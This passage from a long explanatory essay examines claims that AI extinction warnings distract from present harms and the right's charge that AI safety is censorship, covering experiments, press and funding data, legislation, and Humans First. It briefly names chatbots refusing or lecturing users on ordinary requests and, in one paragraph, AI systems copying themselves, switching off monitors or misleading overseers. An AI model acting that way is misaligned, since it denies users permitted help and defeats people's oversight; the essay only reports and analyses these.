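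Emily Bender, Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Mitchell made the claim forcefully in 2023, after an open letter calling for a pause on AI development cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, their 2021 paper about the harms of large language models. According to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, the four replied on 31 March, accusing the letter of fearmongering and hype. In DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, they argued that the harms are already here and come from people and corporations that deploy automated systems, so regulators should concentrate on transparency, accountability and exploitative labour practices. "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have," Mitchell said in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*.

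In June 2023 the journal *Nature* ran an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". The philosopher Huw Price, who disagreed with it, quotes its main charges in *Big bang, low bar* (2024). The editors compared the talk to "a magician's sleight of hand" and wrote that the idea of an all-powerful machine "encourages investment and weakens arguments for regulating the industry". These charges are about responsibility as well as attention, because companies don't have to answer for what they have already done if the danger lies in what a future machine might do.

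People in the AI industry made the claim too. *Attention on AI X-Risk Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI* (Grunewald 2023) collects nine examples from June to November 2023, including statements by Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, and Aidan Gomez, who runs the AI company Cohere. Few of the nine make clear what talk of extinction is supposed to displace. There are four possibilities, and each needs different evidence.

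| What is displaced | How it would happen | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about extinction worry less about bias, fraud or lost jobs. | Experiments and opinion surveys |
| Press coverage | Editors give extinction the space they would have given to present harms. | Counts of articles over time |
| Research money | Funders pay for work on future systems instead of existing ones. | Grant records, and evidence of what donors would otherwise have funded |
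| Legislation | Lawmakers regulate hypothetical systems and leave existing ones alone. | A comparison of laws passed, weakened and dropped |

### Public concern

Most statements of the claim don't explain how talk of extinction would distract from present harms. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and Lajoie argue in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that people and institutions have finite attention, and that people take cues from each other about where to direct it. Grunewald accepts that attention is finite but points out that a new worry about extinction could draw it from subjects unrelated to AI rather than from AI's present harms, or could lead people to notice AI's other faults.

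In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim on 10,800 people. They ran three online experiments in 2024, with 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Some participants read five headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with the article's opening lines. Others read about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. The headlines were real ones that ChatGPT had rewritten in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ only in content.

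Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how many points reading about extinction moved the ratings on each scale. An asterisk marks results that remained statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

| Rating | Scale | February | May | June |
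|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28* | – | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1–5 | +0.18* | – | +0.12 |
| AI's capability to cause present harm | 1–10 | – | – | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harm | 1–10 | – | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of present harm | 1–10 | – | −0.42 | +0.11 |

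As expected, the headlines about extinction made people more concerned about catastrophe. They also tended to raise ratings of AI's capability to do present harm, whereas distraction would have lowered them. In June, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read, and as roughly equal in impact.

Only the fall of 0.42 in May supports the critics. After correction, its P-value was 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. The larger June experiment found a small rise. However, its reported P-value of 0.45 implies a margin of error of nearly 0.3 points either way, so a true fall of up to about 0.2 points remains possible. The experiments are therefore strong evidence against a large distraction effect on individuals, but they cannot exclude a slight one.

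Hoes and Gilardi's experiments have other limits. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and balanced them by ideology and gender, but did not draw a random sample of either country. Five headlines are also much less exposure than months of news. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes was careful to say that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

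Citing the experiments as evidence about laws is a more serious problem, because participants could rate every kind of harm a ten, but a parliament has limited time to debate bills. Legislators could neglect present harms even if voters stayed as worried about them as ever, for instance because a few well-connected advisers persuaded a committee to hear about superintelligence first. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals, but leaves open what they imply about funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

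Grunewald studied behaviour instead of survey answers, using Google searches from January 2022 onwards. In a simple statistical model, a rise of one standard deviation in searches about existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in searches about copyright, a fall of 0.1 in searches for "AI ethics", and a rise of 0.3 in searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, which Buolamwini founded. For most topics, the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. The model also assumes that no outside factor affected both kinds of search, which Grunewald admits is false. A simpler comparison also gives little sign of distraction, since searches for "AI ethics" were one standard deviation higher after the warnings of spring 2023 than between ChatGPT's release and those warnings.

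Grunewald is not neutral, having disclosed in the post a job in AI governance and more sympathy with AI safety than with AI ethics. Grunewald is now a senior researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), working on data centre security and export controls for AI chips.

### Press coverage

Some critics blame journalists as much as the people they interview. The University of Washington's *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today* summarises a paper by academic ethicists. They accuse technology leaders and "spotlight-seeking luminaries" of monopolising the discussion, and they accuse reporters of inviting them to do so.

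Extinction did not dominate news coverage of AI harms between January 2022 and October 2024. In *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) collected 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that reported harm or danger from AI in that period. Only 7.2% mentioned existential risks. About half dealt with harms to society, such as lost jobs and political manipulation, and a third with legal matters and rights. Discrimination alone appeared in 13% of the articles and privacy in almost 14%. Environmental damage, however, appeared in only 1.9%, far fewer than mentioned existential risks.

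These figures show that extinction does not dominate news about the dangers of AI. They leave open whether discrimination would have received more coverage without the coverage of extinction, because Allaham and colleagues report shares for the whole period and do not compare the periods before and after spring 2023. Their count also gives a front-page interview the same weight as a passing sentence. A language model sorted the harms into categories, and in a test on 1,060 summaries of harms it put about 15% in a plainly wrong category.

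Some articles about present harms do not serve the purposes of AI ethics. Among the American outlets in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, right-leaning outlets covered "discrimination and toxicity" in 36% of their articles on AI's harms, compared with 25% for left-leaning outlets. Some of the right-leaning outlets were complaining that chatbots discriminate against conservatives.

Vague warnings about AI may have displaced coverage of specific risks, both present and future. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) found that after ChatGPT came out, journalists used the language of warning and risk more, and wrote more often of "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without specifying any. Such articles are of little use to a reader who wants to know whether a landlord's screening software is fair, or to one worried about losing control of AI.

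### Research money

In October 2023, Buolamwini wrote that putting hypothetical harms first "shifts the flow of valuable resources and legislative attention". The funding is lopsided. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp, in a position paper for AlgorithmWatch, cite $336 million that Open Philanthropy directed to AI safety research on alignment, as well as grants from OpenAI and the Alignment Project, a British-led fund with government backing. They add that research on existential risk receives a large part of the alignment money, leaving less for nearer dangers such as chatbots that manipulate their users' emotions.

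Organisations in AI ethics nonetheless raised more after the warnings of 2023 than before. Grunewald lists grants from the Ford Foundation, one of their main funders. In 2021 Ford gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or about $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave the group $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ford's yearly funding for DAIR rose from about $333,000 to $550,000. In November 2023 ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without setting a date. Foundations can take months to decide on a grant, so these figures may be too early to show a change of mood.

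Grant records also cannot show what a donor would have done otherwise. Open Philanthropy grew out of a movement that first gave mainly to people in extreme poverty, so if its money had not gone to AI safety, it seems more likely to have gone to malaria charities than to DAIR. *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, by Campos and Schiff, reports that the field's earliest funding also came from a small group of private donors. The claim is more plausible for public research budgets, where ministers choose between projects, and for the time of researchers who could work on either subject, though nobody seems to have measured the effect in either case.

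Other pressures affect what safety teams inside companies work on. *Brainrot* (2026) suggests that firms give priority to harms that are easy to identify or already covered by law, such as discrimination and hate speech. Lost skills and addiction are harder to identify and less covered by law. This explanation is also untested, but if it is right, firms neglect these harms because no regulator asks about them.

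Experts still worry about AI risks other than extinction. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts from around the world chose the three areas of AI risk that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. The most common choice was weapons and cyberattacks, at 27%, followed by concentrated power at 24% and disinformation at 22%. Asking about only five years favours nearer dangers, though many people in AI safety expect trouble within that time.

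### Legislation

The claim about laws matters most, because a statute can protect people whether or not the public is paying attention. Whittaker said in June 2023 that "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story" was hijacking attention from the problem regulation needs to solve. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* summarises the milder view of members of Britain's House of Lords. They thought fears for human existence were exaggerated and did not want them to distract policymakers from cyberattacks, child abuse material and disinformation, but they accepted that nobody could rule out catastrophe.

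President Biden's executive order on AI, signed in October 2023, was the first big test of whether fear of extinction had displaced other concerns. It covered bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs alongside the dangers of the most capable models, and Buolamwini called it "quite comprehensive". Grunewald found critics in AI ethics who thought the order hard to enforce or too focused on applications, but none who complained that it neglected present harms. Between June and November 2023, members of Congress from both parties also introduced bills on privacy, workers' rights, deepfakes and electoral interference, though bills are easy to introduce and Congress passed very little.

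The AI safety summit that Britain held the following month gives the critics more support. Three of its four discussions of risk dealt with subjects related to existential risk, while one covered democracy, civil rights and fairness together. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle bias and misinformation. That division of labour is reasonable only if ministers put comparable effort into the other processes. By the Paris summit of 2025, policymakers had moved away from existential risk, as Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* notes with approval.

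The European Union has legislated on both catastrophic risks and present harms. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) compared rules for general-purpose AI in four areas, including systemic risk assessment and serious incident reporting. Only the EU had binding laws in all four areas that applied to AI in general rather than to particular industries. The same law, the AI Act, also regulates AI in hiring, credit and policing. California used separate laws. In September 2025 its governor signed one requiring developers of the largest models to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk, and two weeks later he signed another requiring operators of companion chatbots to have procedures for users who talk about suicide. That autumn he also vetoed a bill on automated decisions about workers, so the state's record on present harms was mixed.

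In these cases, laws prompted partly by fear of catastrophe came alongside laws on present harms, which is enough to reject the claim that one regularly replaces the other. The cases don't rule out a narrower claim that rules on bias or labour would have come sooner or been stricter if lawmakers had heard less about extinction. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) uses scores for how extensively more than 1,000 laws and other documents cover each of 24 risks. Comparing such scores for documents from before and after spring 2023 would begin to test the narrower claim by showing which subjects gained coverage. The comparison would miss abandoned amendments and most general laws that apply to AI without mentioning it, such as those against discrimination.

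Narayanan's change of mind carries some weight because he doubts that superintelligence is near and has little reason to help AI safety. In March 2023 he and Kapoor had objected that the pause letter proposed nothing against careless misinformation, the unpaid use of artists' work or leaks of personal data (Fortune's *Here are 5 reasons people are dunking on that call* (2023)). In 2025, prompted by Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, he wrote that he had been "wrong about the distraction argument" and had thought so for more than a year. He saw no sign of distraction in policy either. He argued that since Biden's order, the coalitions for AI safety and AI ethics had often benefited from each other despite being unwilling to work together. Both lost provisions when Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, since it had covered bias as well as dangerous capabilities.

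### Who sets the agenda

A critic could accept all this and reply that a count of laws doesn't measure companies' influence over which questions lawmakers ask. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp argue that extinction is a convenient danger for an AI company to discuss, because its profits are safe if the systems stay under control and no longer matter if they don't. Meanwhile, the company can fund safety research and look responsible. They also trace a route into Congress through a fellowship paid for by Open Philanthropy, which placed a technology specialist with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022. Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the Senate's work on AI policy.

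The fellowship shows access to Heinrich's office, but showing distraction would require finding something the office would otherwise have done about present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) raises the same difficulty with each step of the companies' supposed strategy. ChatGPT could have caused the surges in both investment and fear, without the fear causing the investment. Companies' own publications show plenty of concern about immediate harms, which can damage their brands. The paper concedes that technology executives who resist regulation while offering to regulate themselves could distract from present harms, though they could do so with or without talk of extinction.

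Loi, Müller and Spielkamp also argue that work on near and distant dangers could in theory be complementary, but not while longtermist calculations let extinction outweigh any present harm. This is a good reason not to let a strict longtermist divide up a fixed budget, but legislators rarely reason like strict longtermists.

### Remedies that serve both

Several writers think concerns about extinction risk and present harms support each other. Brauner and Chan (2023), in *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, recommend audits and human oversight, which would help against both biased and uncontrollable systems. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that the social and political damage AI does today can make later catastrophes more likely. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp describe a similar path, in which rights violations weaken democracy and leave society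 unable to coordinate against any large threat, and they complain that longtermists neglect it.

The remedies for present harms and extinction risk sometimes conflict. Some critics of the industry want companies to release their models openly, so that outsiders can examine them for bias and no firm controls the technology. Many people in AI safety fear that nobody could recall a dangerous model after such a release. A legislature has to choose between these positions, and the choice depends on how dangerous the models are.

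Grunewald concludes that the dispute about distraction is really about the size of the risk, as Brennan concluded about longtermism. If the chance of extinction is negligible, any time spent on it is wasted, even if nobody pays less attention to bias, but if the chance is substantial, taking some attention from other subjects may be justified. Price adds that wrongly dismissing the risk would do far more harm than wrongly taking it seriously. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident in ten million flights, and Price thinks a technology that could kill everyone should be at least that safe, so anyone dismissing the danger would need to be extraordinarily sure of being right. One objection is that this reasoning would let anyone demand attention by inventing a large enough disaster. Price answers that the probabilities claimed for AI are far from tiny and that leading scientists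 in the field take them seriously, though others of similar standing do not.

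## The charge that AI safety is censorship

Some critics on the right also think that talk of extinction distracts from the real problem, which for them is control over speech. The Dossier's *The 'AI Safety' Movement Is About Thought Control, Not Runaway Superintelligence* calls the fear of a machine uprising "largely a distraction" from AI systems that determine which ideas people encounter. Improve the News' *David Sacks Says AI Threat is 'Orwellian' Not Existential* attributes a similar view to Sacks.

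People who call AI safety censorship may mean that safety training makes chatbots refuse questions or slant their answers. They may mean that government rules on AI would restrict what people and machines can say. Or they may mean that people who used to research misinformation on social media now do the same work under the name of AI safety. Any of these claims could be true without the others, but politicians who make one often cite evidence for another.

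### Three meanings of the charge

The complaint about chatbots starts from how companies train them. After its first round of training, a language model will continue almost any text, including a racist joke or a recipe for nerve gas. Developers then train it further on judgements about which answers are better, many of them made by people hired to compare answers. Anthropic also uses a method it calls Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles. Both methods train the model towards somebody's idea of a good answer. The same process that teaches it to refuse the nerve gas recipe can also teach it to lecture users about politics.

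The Dossier, a conservative newsletter, makes this charge and suggests that readers test it by asking a chatbot for text that questions climate policy or election integrity. It also recommends a test associated with Elon Musk, which is to ask whether the chatbot would misgender Caitlyn Jenner, a transgender former athlete, if that were the only way to stop a nuclear apocalypse. The Dossier says chatbots respond with a lecture on gender identity. A better-documented case is Google's Gemini, which in February 2024 drew racially diverse Vikings, popes and American founders. Google apologised and stopped it from drawing people for several months. Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*, which is unsympathetic to the Republican campaign, also refers to "the center-left values of the leading chatbots".

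These examples show a slant in some models at some times, but they don't establish who caused it. Models also pick up opinions from the text they first learn from, and companies that fear lawsuits or bad publicity have their own reasons to avoid giving offence. Gemini's pictures of Vikings came from an attempt to avoid racial stereotypes, which is a concern of AI ethics but not particularly of research on keeping AI systems under human control.

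The First Amendment to the US constitution restrains the government, so a company that decides what its own chatbot will say does not violate it. The complaint about government rules therefore depends on officials ordering or pressing companies to suppress something. Republicans who make this complaint cite official lists of AI risks that include misinformation and bias. They argue that companies required to reduce these risks will have to suppress whatever officials regard as false or offensive.

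Critics who compare AI safety to misinformation research object to people and institutions more than to rules. The Dossier argued that "safety" now serves the purpose that "misinformation" served "during the covid era". A Senate Commerce Committee document on CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, likewise warned that "anti-free speech bureaucrats" had turned from social media to AI. Both drew on the Republican campaign against misinformation researchers that followed the 2020 election. The comparison became most explicit in September 2026, when Sacks's *This is Trust & Safety 2.0* (2026) applied it to outside evaluators of AI companies, and Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) named people said to have changed fields. Such moves show that the two fields share some staff, but whether the fields do the same work depends on what those people do in their new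 jobs.

### Letters and reports from Congress

Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, set out one of the most detailed versions of the charge in a letter to the attorney general on 21 November 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The letter was prompted by a conference in San Francisco that week on safety frameworks for the most advanced AI models. The British government's AI Safety Institute was hosting it with the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British non-profit research organisation. Cruz alleged that the Centre had broken the law by failing to register as a foreign agent. He also alleged that people who warn of AI risks want standards that would let officials "censor disfavored code and AI-generated material".

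The evidence on foreign influence was thin. As Cruz explained, the Foreign Agents Registration Act covers those who engage in American politics for a foreign principal, at its request, under its direction or largely with its money. He showed that the Centre was British, that most of its directors were foreign citizens and that its American branch had only a "virtual office". He also showed that it had tried to influence policy by answering the government's requests for comment, speaking at a Senate forum and lobbying in Washington, and that a draft federal guide to preventing misuse of AI cited it several times. But he produced no evidence of instructions or payment from the British government, only of "research collaborations" with its institute. He also called the Centre a "principal of a foreign agent", which would require those acting for it to register. Cruz may have meant that the American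 branch was acting for its British parent, but he asked for the Centre's own registration.

Cruz had better evidence on censorship. Guidance issued under Biden's executive order was meant to help developers reduce "mis- and disinformation or hate speech and other harmful content". The European Union's AI Act counts the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the risks of AI. Both official texts address what AI systems say. The American guidance was voluntary, but companies that sell to the government or expect stricter rules later may feel obliged to follow such advice. Cruz could reasonably worry about who would decide what counted as disinformation.

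That evidence doesn't support what he wrote about AI safety researchers. Cruz said that technocrats and academics define the risks to safety as disinformation, "bias and underrepresentation" and environmental harm. He cited, among other works, the interim version of an international scientific report on AI safety led by Bengio. The report covers those subjects, but it also covers loss of control, which Cruz left out. He inferred the Centre's focus on "left-wing social policy" from its mention of unemployment and inequality as risks of AI, neither of which has much to do with speech.

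Cruz asked the Justice Department for its records on the Centre by 12 December. FedScoop reported that the department did not immediately comment, and Coulter reported for Reuters that the Centre knew of the request. The letter was not binding, and the administration that received it had two months left in office. Its complaints about policy mattered more than its legal argument, because the next administration shared them. Trump rescinded Biden's order in his first week, and Cruz became chairman of the committee.

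In the House of Representatives, the charge grew out of an inquiry into social media. Hageman, in *Reining in the censorship industrial complex in the age of AI*, describes two reports by a subcommittee of the House Judiciary Committee on which she sat. In the February 2024 report, the subcommittee said that multi-million-dollar National Science Foundation grants to universities and non-profit organisations paid for AI tools to censor online speech "at scale". It also said that officials had tried for years to hide the foundation's role. In the December 2024 report, *Censorship's Next Frontier*, the subcommittee accused the government of seeking control over AI itself.

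The grants are weak evidence that AI safety is censorship. They paid for AI software to use on what people post, and the government could have made all of them without anyone worrying that AI might be dangerous, even if the subcommittee described every grant correctly. The December accusation is more relevant, because a government that shaped how chatbots answer could influence millions of conversations without removing any posts.

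In March 2025 the committee's chairman, Jim Jordan, went looking for proof. He wrote to 16 companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Nvidia and Palantir, asking for their communications with the Biden administration about suppressing content, as Benton Institute's *Chairman Jordan Seeks Documents About Biden-Harris Censorship Pressure on Artificial Intelligence Companies* recounts. The request covered almost any message about moderating a model's training data, inputs or outputs, including discussions inside the companies. His grounds were Biden's order and its provisions on algorithmic discrimination. Engadget's *House GOP subpoenas tech companies over AI 'censorship pressure' from Biden administration* called this an attempt to connect "seemingly distant dots". (Engadget and Platformer described the letters as subpoenas, which would have compelled the companies to answer.)

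An email in which an official told a company to change a chatbot's answers would have been strong evidence for Jordan's case. A year later he was focused on Europe. In the House Judiciary Committee's *Chairman Jordan Probes EU Bureaucrats Hiding Efforts to Censor American Speech* (2026), he reminded ten companies, including OpenAI and Musk's xAI, that subpoenas required them to hand over communications with foreign censors. The companies had by then produced thousands of documents, but these concerned the European Commission and European governments, so they cannot show what Biden's officials asked AI companies to do.

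### The charge in government

Once Trump returned to office, his officials could act on the charge. On 3 June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the new body as "pro-innovation" and "pro-science". Lutnick said that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", but gave no example of the institute censoring anything.

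The new name changed less than Lutnick's words suggested. The centre would still test AI systems and serve as the industry's main contact in government, and FedScoop judged its primary role to be more or less the same. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reports that Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and to resist burdensome regulation of American technology abroad. An administration that believed AI safety testing was simply censorship would have had little reason to keep an office for it. The administration objected to the word "safety" and to some of the subjects grouped under it, but kept much of the work that people in AI safety most wanted the institute to do.

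The executive order on "woke AI" followed on 23 July. At the signing, Trump said that Americans did not want "woke Marxist lunacy in the AI models" (Axios, *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars*, 2025). The order's opening section cites the Gemini pictures, without naming Google, and a chatbot that would not approve of misgendering someone even to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. It tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet two principles (Federal Register, 2025). Models must be truthful and acknowledge uncertainty, and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" that do not favour "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025) notes that the White House budget office was to write the detailed guidance and that national security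 systems could be exempt.

The order used the government's power as a customer. Under its text, as quoted by Axios, officials should be "hesitant to regulate" how privately sold models work, so a company willing to lose federal business could ignore it. But money, like law, can influence what companies do. Officials now had to decide whether a model's answers were neutral, guided by an order that named only one example of dogma, from the left. A company that sells the same model to everyone might also adjust it for everyone. Cruz had warned that officials would use AI rules to impose their views on chatbots, a risk that exists whichever party the officials belong to.

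A cruder example came from Missouri the same month, when the state's attorney general, Andrew Bailey, sent formal demands to Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Meta because their chatbots had allegedly ranked Trump as the most antisemitic of the last five presidents. He called this a "new wave of censorship targeted at our President". Platformer pointed out that his complaint was the opposite of Jordan's, since he was faulting the companies for restraining their models too little. Bailey had led a lawsuit accusing the Biden administration of "jawboning", or using informal pressure to suppress speech. Kazaryan and Haek, writing for the group The Future of Free Speech, accused him of attempting the same thing.

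In February 2026 Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in a dispute that had little to do with what chatbots say. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's model, Claude, for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and the Pentagon labelled it a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic, which stood to lose a defence contract worth up to $200 million and business with other military suppliers, went to court. By then a company could be called "woke" for limiting what its customers did, without evidence that its model gave slanted answers. Those limits could include ones that a conservative suspicious of government surveillance might welcome.

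### What AI systems say and what they do

The censorship charge applies least to research on loss of control. Researchers in that field test whether an AI system will break into other computers, copy itself, switch off the software that monitors it or mislead the people in charge of it. They want to prevent these actions whether the system's politics are conservative or progressive. The Dossier grants that some people in the field are "genuinely looking for a way to protect against runaway superintelligence", though it says many want to impose their worldview.

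The line between saying and doing is not always clear, however. Instructions for growing a dangerous virus are words, and a chatbot that refuses to give them is restricting information. Few critics on the right object to that refusal, and Lutnick's list of priorities included biological and chemical weapons. The critics object to restricting opinions in the same way. Anyone who writes rules for AI can address much of the complaint by naming the dangerous capabilities and leaving out "misinformation", a word that could cover almost any disputed claim.

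A more troubling objection is that AI safety's methods can serve any purpose. Techniques that make a model reliably follow its developer's instructions would also make it follow partisan ones, so the better researchers get at alignment, the more power goes to whoever writes the instructions. The Dossier describes a hypothetical future president, such as Gavin Newsom, the Democratic governor of California, encouraging companies to widen their definition of harmful content through thousands of small, unannounced changes. Bailey's letters suggest that Republicans would be tempted too. This risk is a good reason to make companies publish the principles they train models on and to bar officials from dictating them. It is not a good reason to stop learning to control AI, because a company can slant a model it cannot fully control, as Google did with Gemini.

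People in AI safety have also made the charge easier to believe. The broad definition of AI safety, which Harding and Kirk-Giannini prefer, puts bias and misinformation in the same field as loss of control. Companies describe all sorts of refusals as safety measures. A user whose chatbot cites safety when declining to write a joke has no reason to know that others use the word for preventing a catastrophe. If critics on the left persuaded the field to focus more on present harms such as bias, critics on the right would have more evidence for the censorship charge.

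The Dossier also describes a version of the radical flank effect. It argues that when some people demand a halt to all AI research beyond current capabilities, "let us control what AI can say" sounds like a reasonable compromise. But a halt would not change what existing chatbots say, and someone persuaded by the case for a halt has no obvious reason to settle for stricter moderation. The effect would work as described only if companies or officials offered control over speech as the moderate answer to fears of extinction. People in AI safety more often propose tests of dangerous capabilities, outside audits and reports of serious incidents.

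### Humans First

The charge became harder to sustain in 2026, when Sacks and others made it against supporters of Trump. In summer 2025 Joe Allen, Bannon's former colleague at *War Room*, began discussing a popular movement with leaders of the Center for AI Safety, the non-profit whose director advises xAI. In January 2026 two of the Center's staff incorporated the group that became Humans First, which opened to the public in March with separate wings for the left and the right. Amy Kremer led the wing for the right. She had organised some of the first protests of the Tea Party, the conservative movement of 2009, and helped organise the rally that preceded the attack on the Capitol on 6 January 2021. Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* tells this history and discloses that Coefficient Giving is Transformer's main funder.

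Sacks dismissed the group that spring as "a censorship power play dressed up in safety language", a remark Raw Story's *Trump's tech allies are losing a fight they didn't see coming* quotes from the *Washington Post*. The same phrase appears in The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, which argues that effective altruists built Humans First because conservatives would not listen to them directly. The Dossier's publisher, Jordan Schachtel, is also a policy adviser at Innovation Council Action, an advocacy group on the industry's side. Sacks had made a similar argument in November 2025, claiming that "propaganda money" from Open Philanthropy had turned Americans against AI (Fortune, 2025). His evidence was a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. That gap cannot show what the money did, because China and the United States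 differ in so many other ways.

The Dossier is largely right about where Humans First came from. The Center for AI Safety lent the group its first money, which the group had not repaid by August 2026. Kremer would not tell Transformer how much the loan was. The Center had received more than $10.5 million from Open Philanthropy between November 2022 and early 2024. Kremer replied that Moskovitz had not given to the Center for several years and that Humans First had taken none of his money. "I don't know who he is," she told the Washington Examiner (*From effective altruists to MAGA*, 2026). Since the Center's money helped start the group, her reply doesn't refute the charge that it began as "astroturf", a campaign by wealthy backers made to look like a popular movement.

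A group's funding does not show whether it wants to censor anyone. The Dossier says that Humans First would impose "content governance standards", but it quotes no proposal by the group to regulate political opinions. In May 2026 more than 60 Trump loyalists, including Bannon, signed a Humans First letter asking the president to have the government examine and approve the most powerful models before release. In the letter, as quoted in Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026), they blamed "unelected elites" at the companies for experimenting on the public, whereas Cruz had warned against "unelected bureaucrats".

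An approval system could still be used for censorship. An agency that can block a release can bargain over anything, including a chatbot's politics, unless the law limits its grounds for refusal. Kremer is also partly motivated by what chatbots say. She told the Washington Examiner that she got involved because of children manipulated by chatbots and adults who got help with crimes or suicide. But Raw Story reports that the group's fight with Sacks over federal policy was about models' ability to hack computers. Trump eventually signed a weaker oversight order than the group had wanted, and Kremer called it a win.

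Conservatives in the movement deny being fronts for other people's beliefs. Kremer turned the censorship charge on the industry when she announced the group's new direction, saying that "the same Big Tech billionaires who deplatformed President Trump" now want to develop dangerous AI without restraint. Allen told Transformer that he had never been convinced AI would bring collective ruin. He objects that transhumanism places human invention above God's creation, and he thinks warnings about AI can support a popular movement even if they are exaggerated. The Dossier accepts that Bannon and the broadcaster Glenn Beck may have reached their views independently, but says effective altruists "harvested" them.

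Many Republicans share these conservatives' concern about AI. In a 2025 Pew Research poll, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI. An AI Policy Institute poll that Kremer cites found that 77% of Republicans and 82% of Democrats favoured regulatory guardrails. The division on the right between technology investors and populists such as Bannon is mainly among its leaders. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* places Cruz with the investors and the broadcaster Tucker Carlson with the populists. In the example of the hundred votes, the 40 on the right would no longer vote as a block. Some would abolish the agency, while others would give it the power to approve new models.

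The attacks affected Humans First, which became a purely conservative organisation in April 2026 with Kremer as chair, while its left wing began to form a separate one. Kremer explained the split by saying that the two sides spoke different languages and that followers would not trust leaders tied to the other party, but Transformer concluded that the criticism from the right had played a significant role. Allen left because he wanted the group to belong to neither party. The change didn't satisfy the critics. Nathan Leamer, who helps run the advocacy arm of a fund backed by Andreessen's firm, compared Kremer to a leader of the storming of the Bastille. By August conservative outlets were disavowing the group as a left-aligned front, according to Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* (2026). The group's spokesman, Chris Barron, answered complaints about anti-Trump signs at its protests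 by saying that Trump's movement had grown by winning converts.

More money followed in July 2026, when the advocacy group Public First Action announced a $15 million project to build support for AI safeguards among Republicans, according to *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026). Critics can call such spending proof that outsiders are buying a conservative following, while supporters can call it ordinary persuasion. The new groups' proposals are better evidence of their aims than the spending is. Humans First published its "America First AI Policy" in October, and the headline of Gold's (2026) report, *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions*, highlighted its measures on trade and immigration.

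## September 2026, when both sets of critics spoke at once

The left's criticism of AI safety had been loudest in 2023, and the right's had grown since 2024. In September 2026 both reached a large audience within days of each other, after a researcher resigned from Anthropic and the heads of three leading AI companies spoke in favour of slower development.

### The resignation and the calls to slow down

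On 8 September Jacob Coxon announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives" in a race to build superintelligence (Associated Press, *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*, 2026). His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, 2026).

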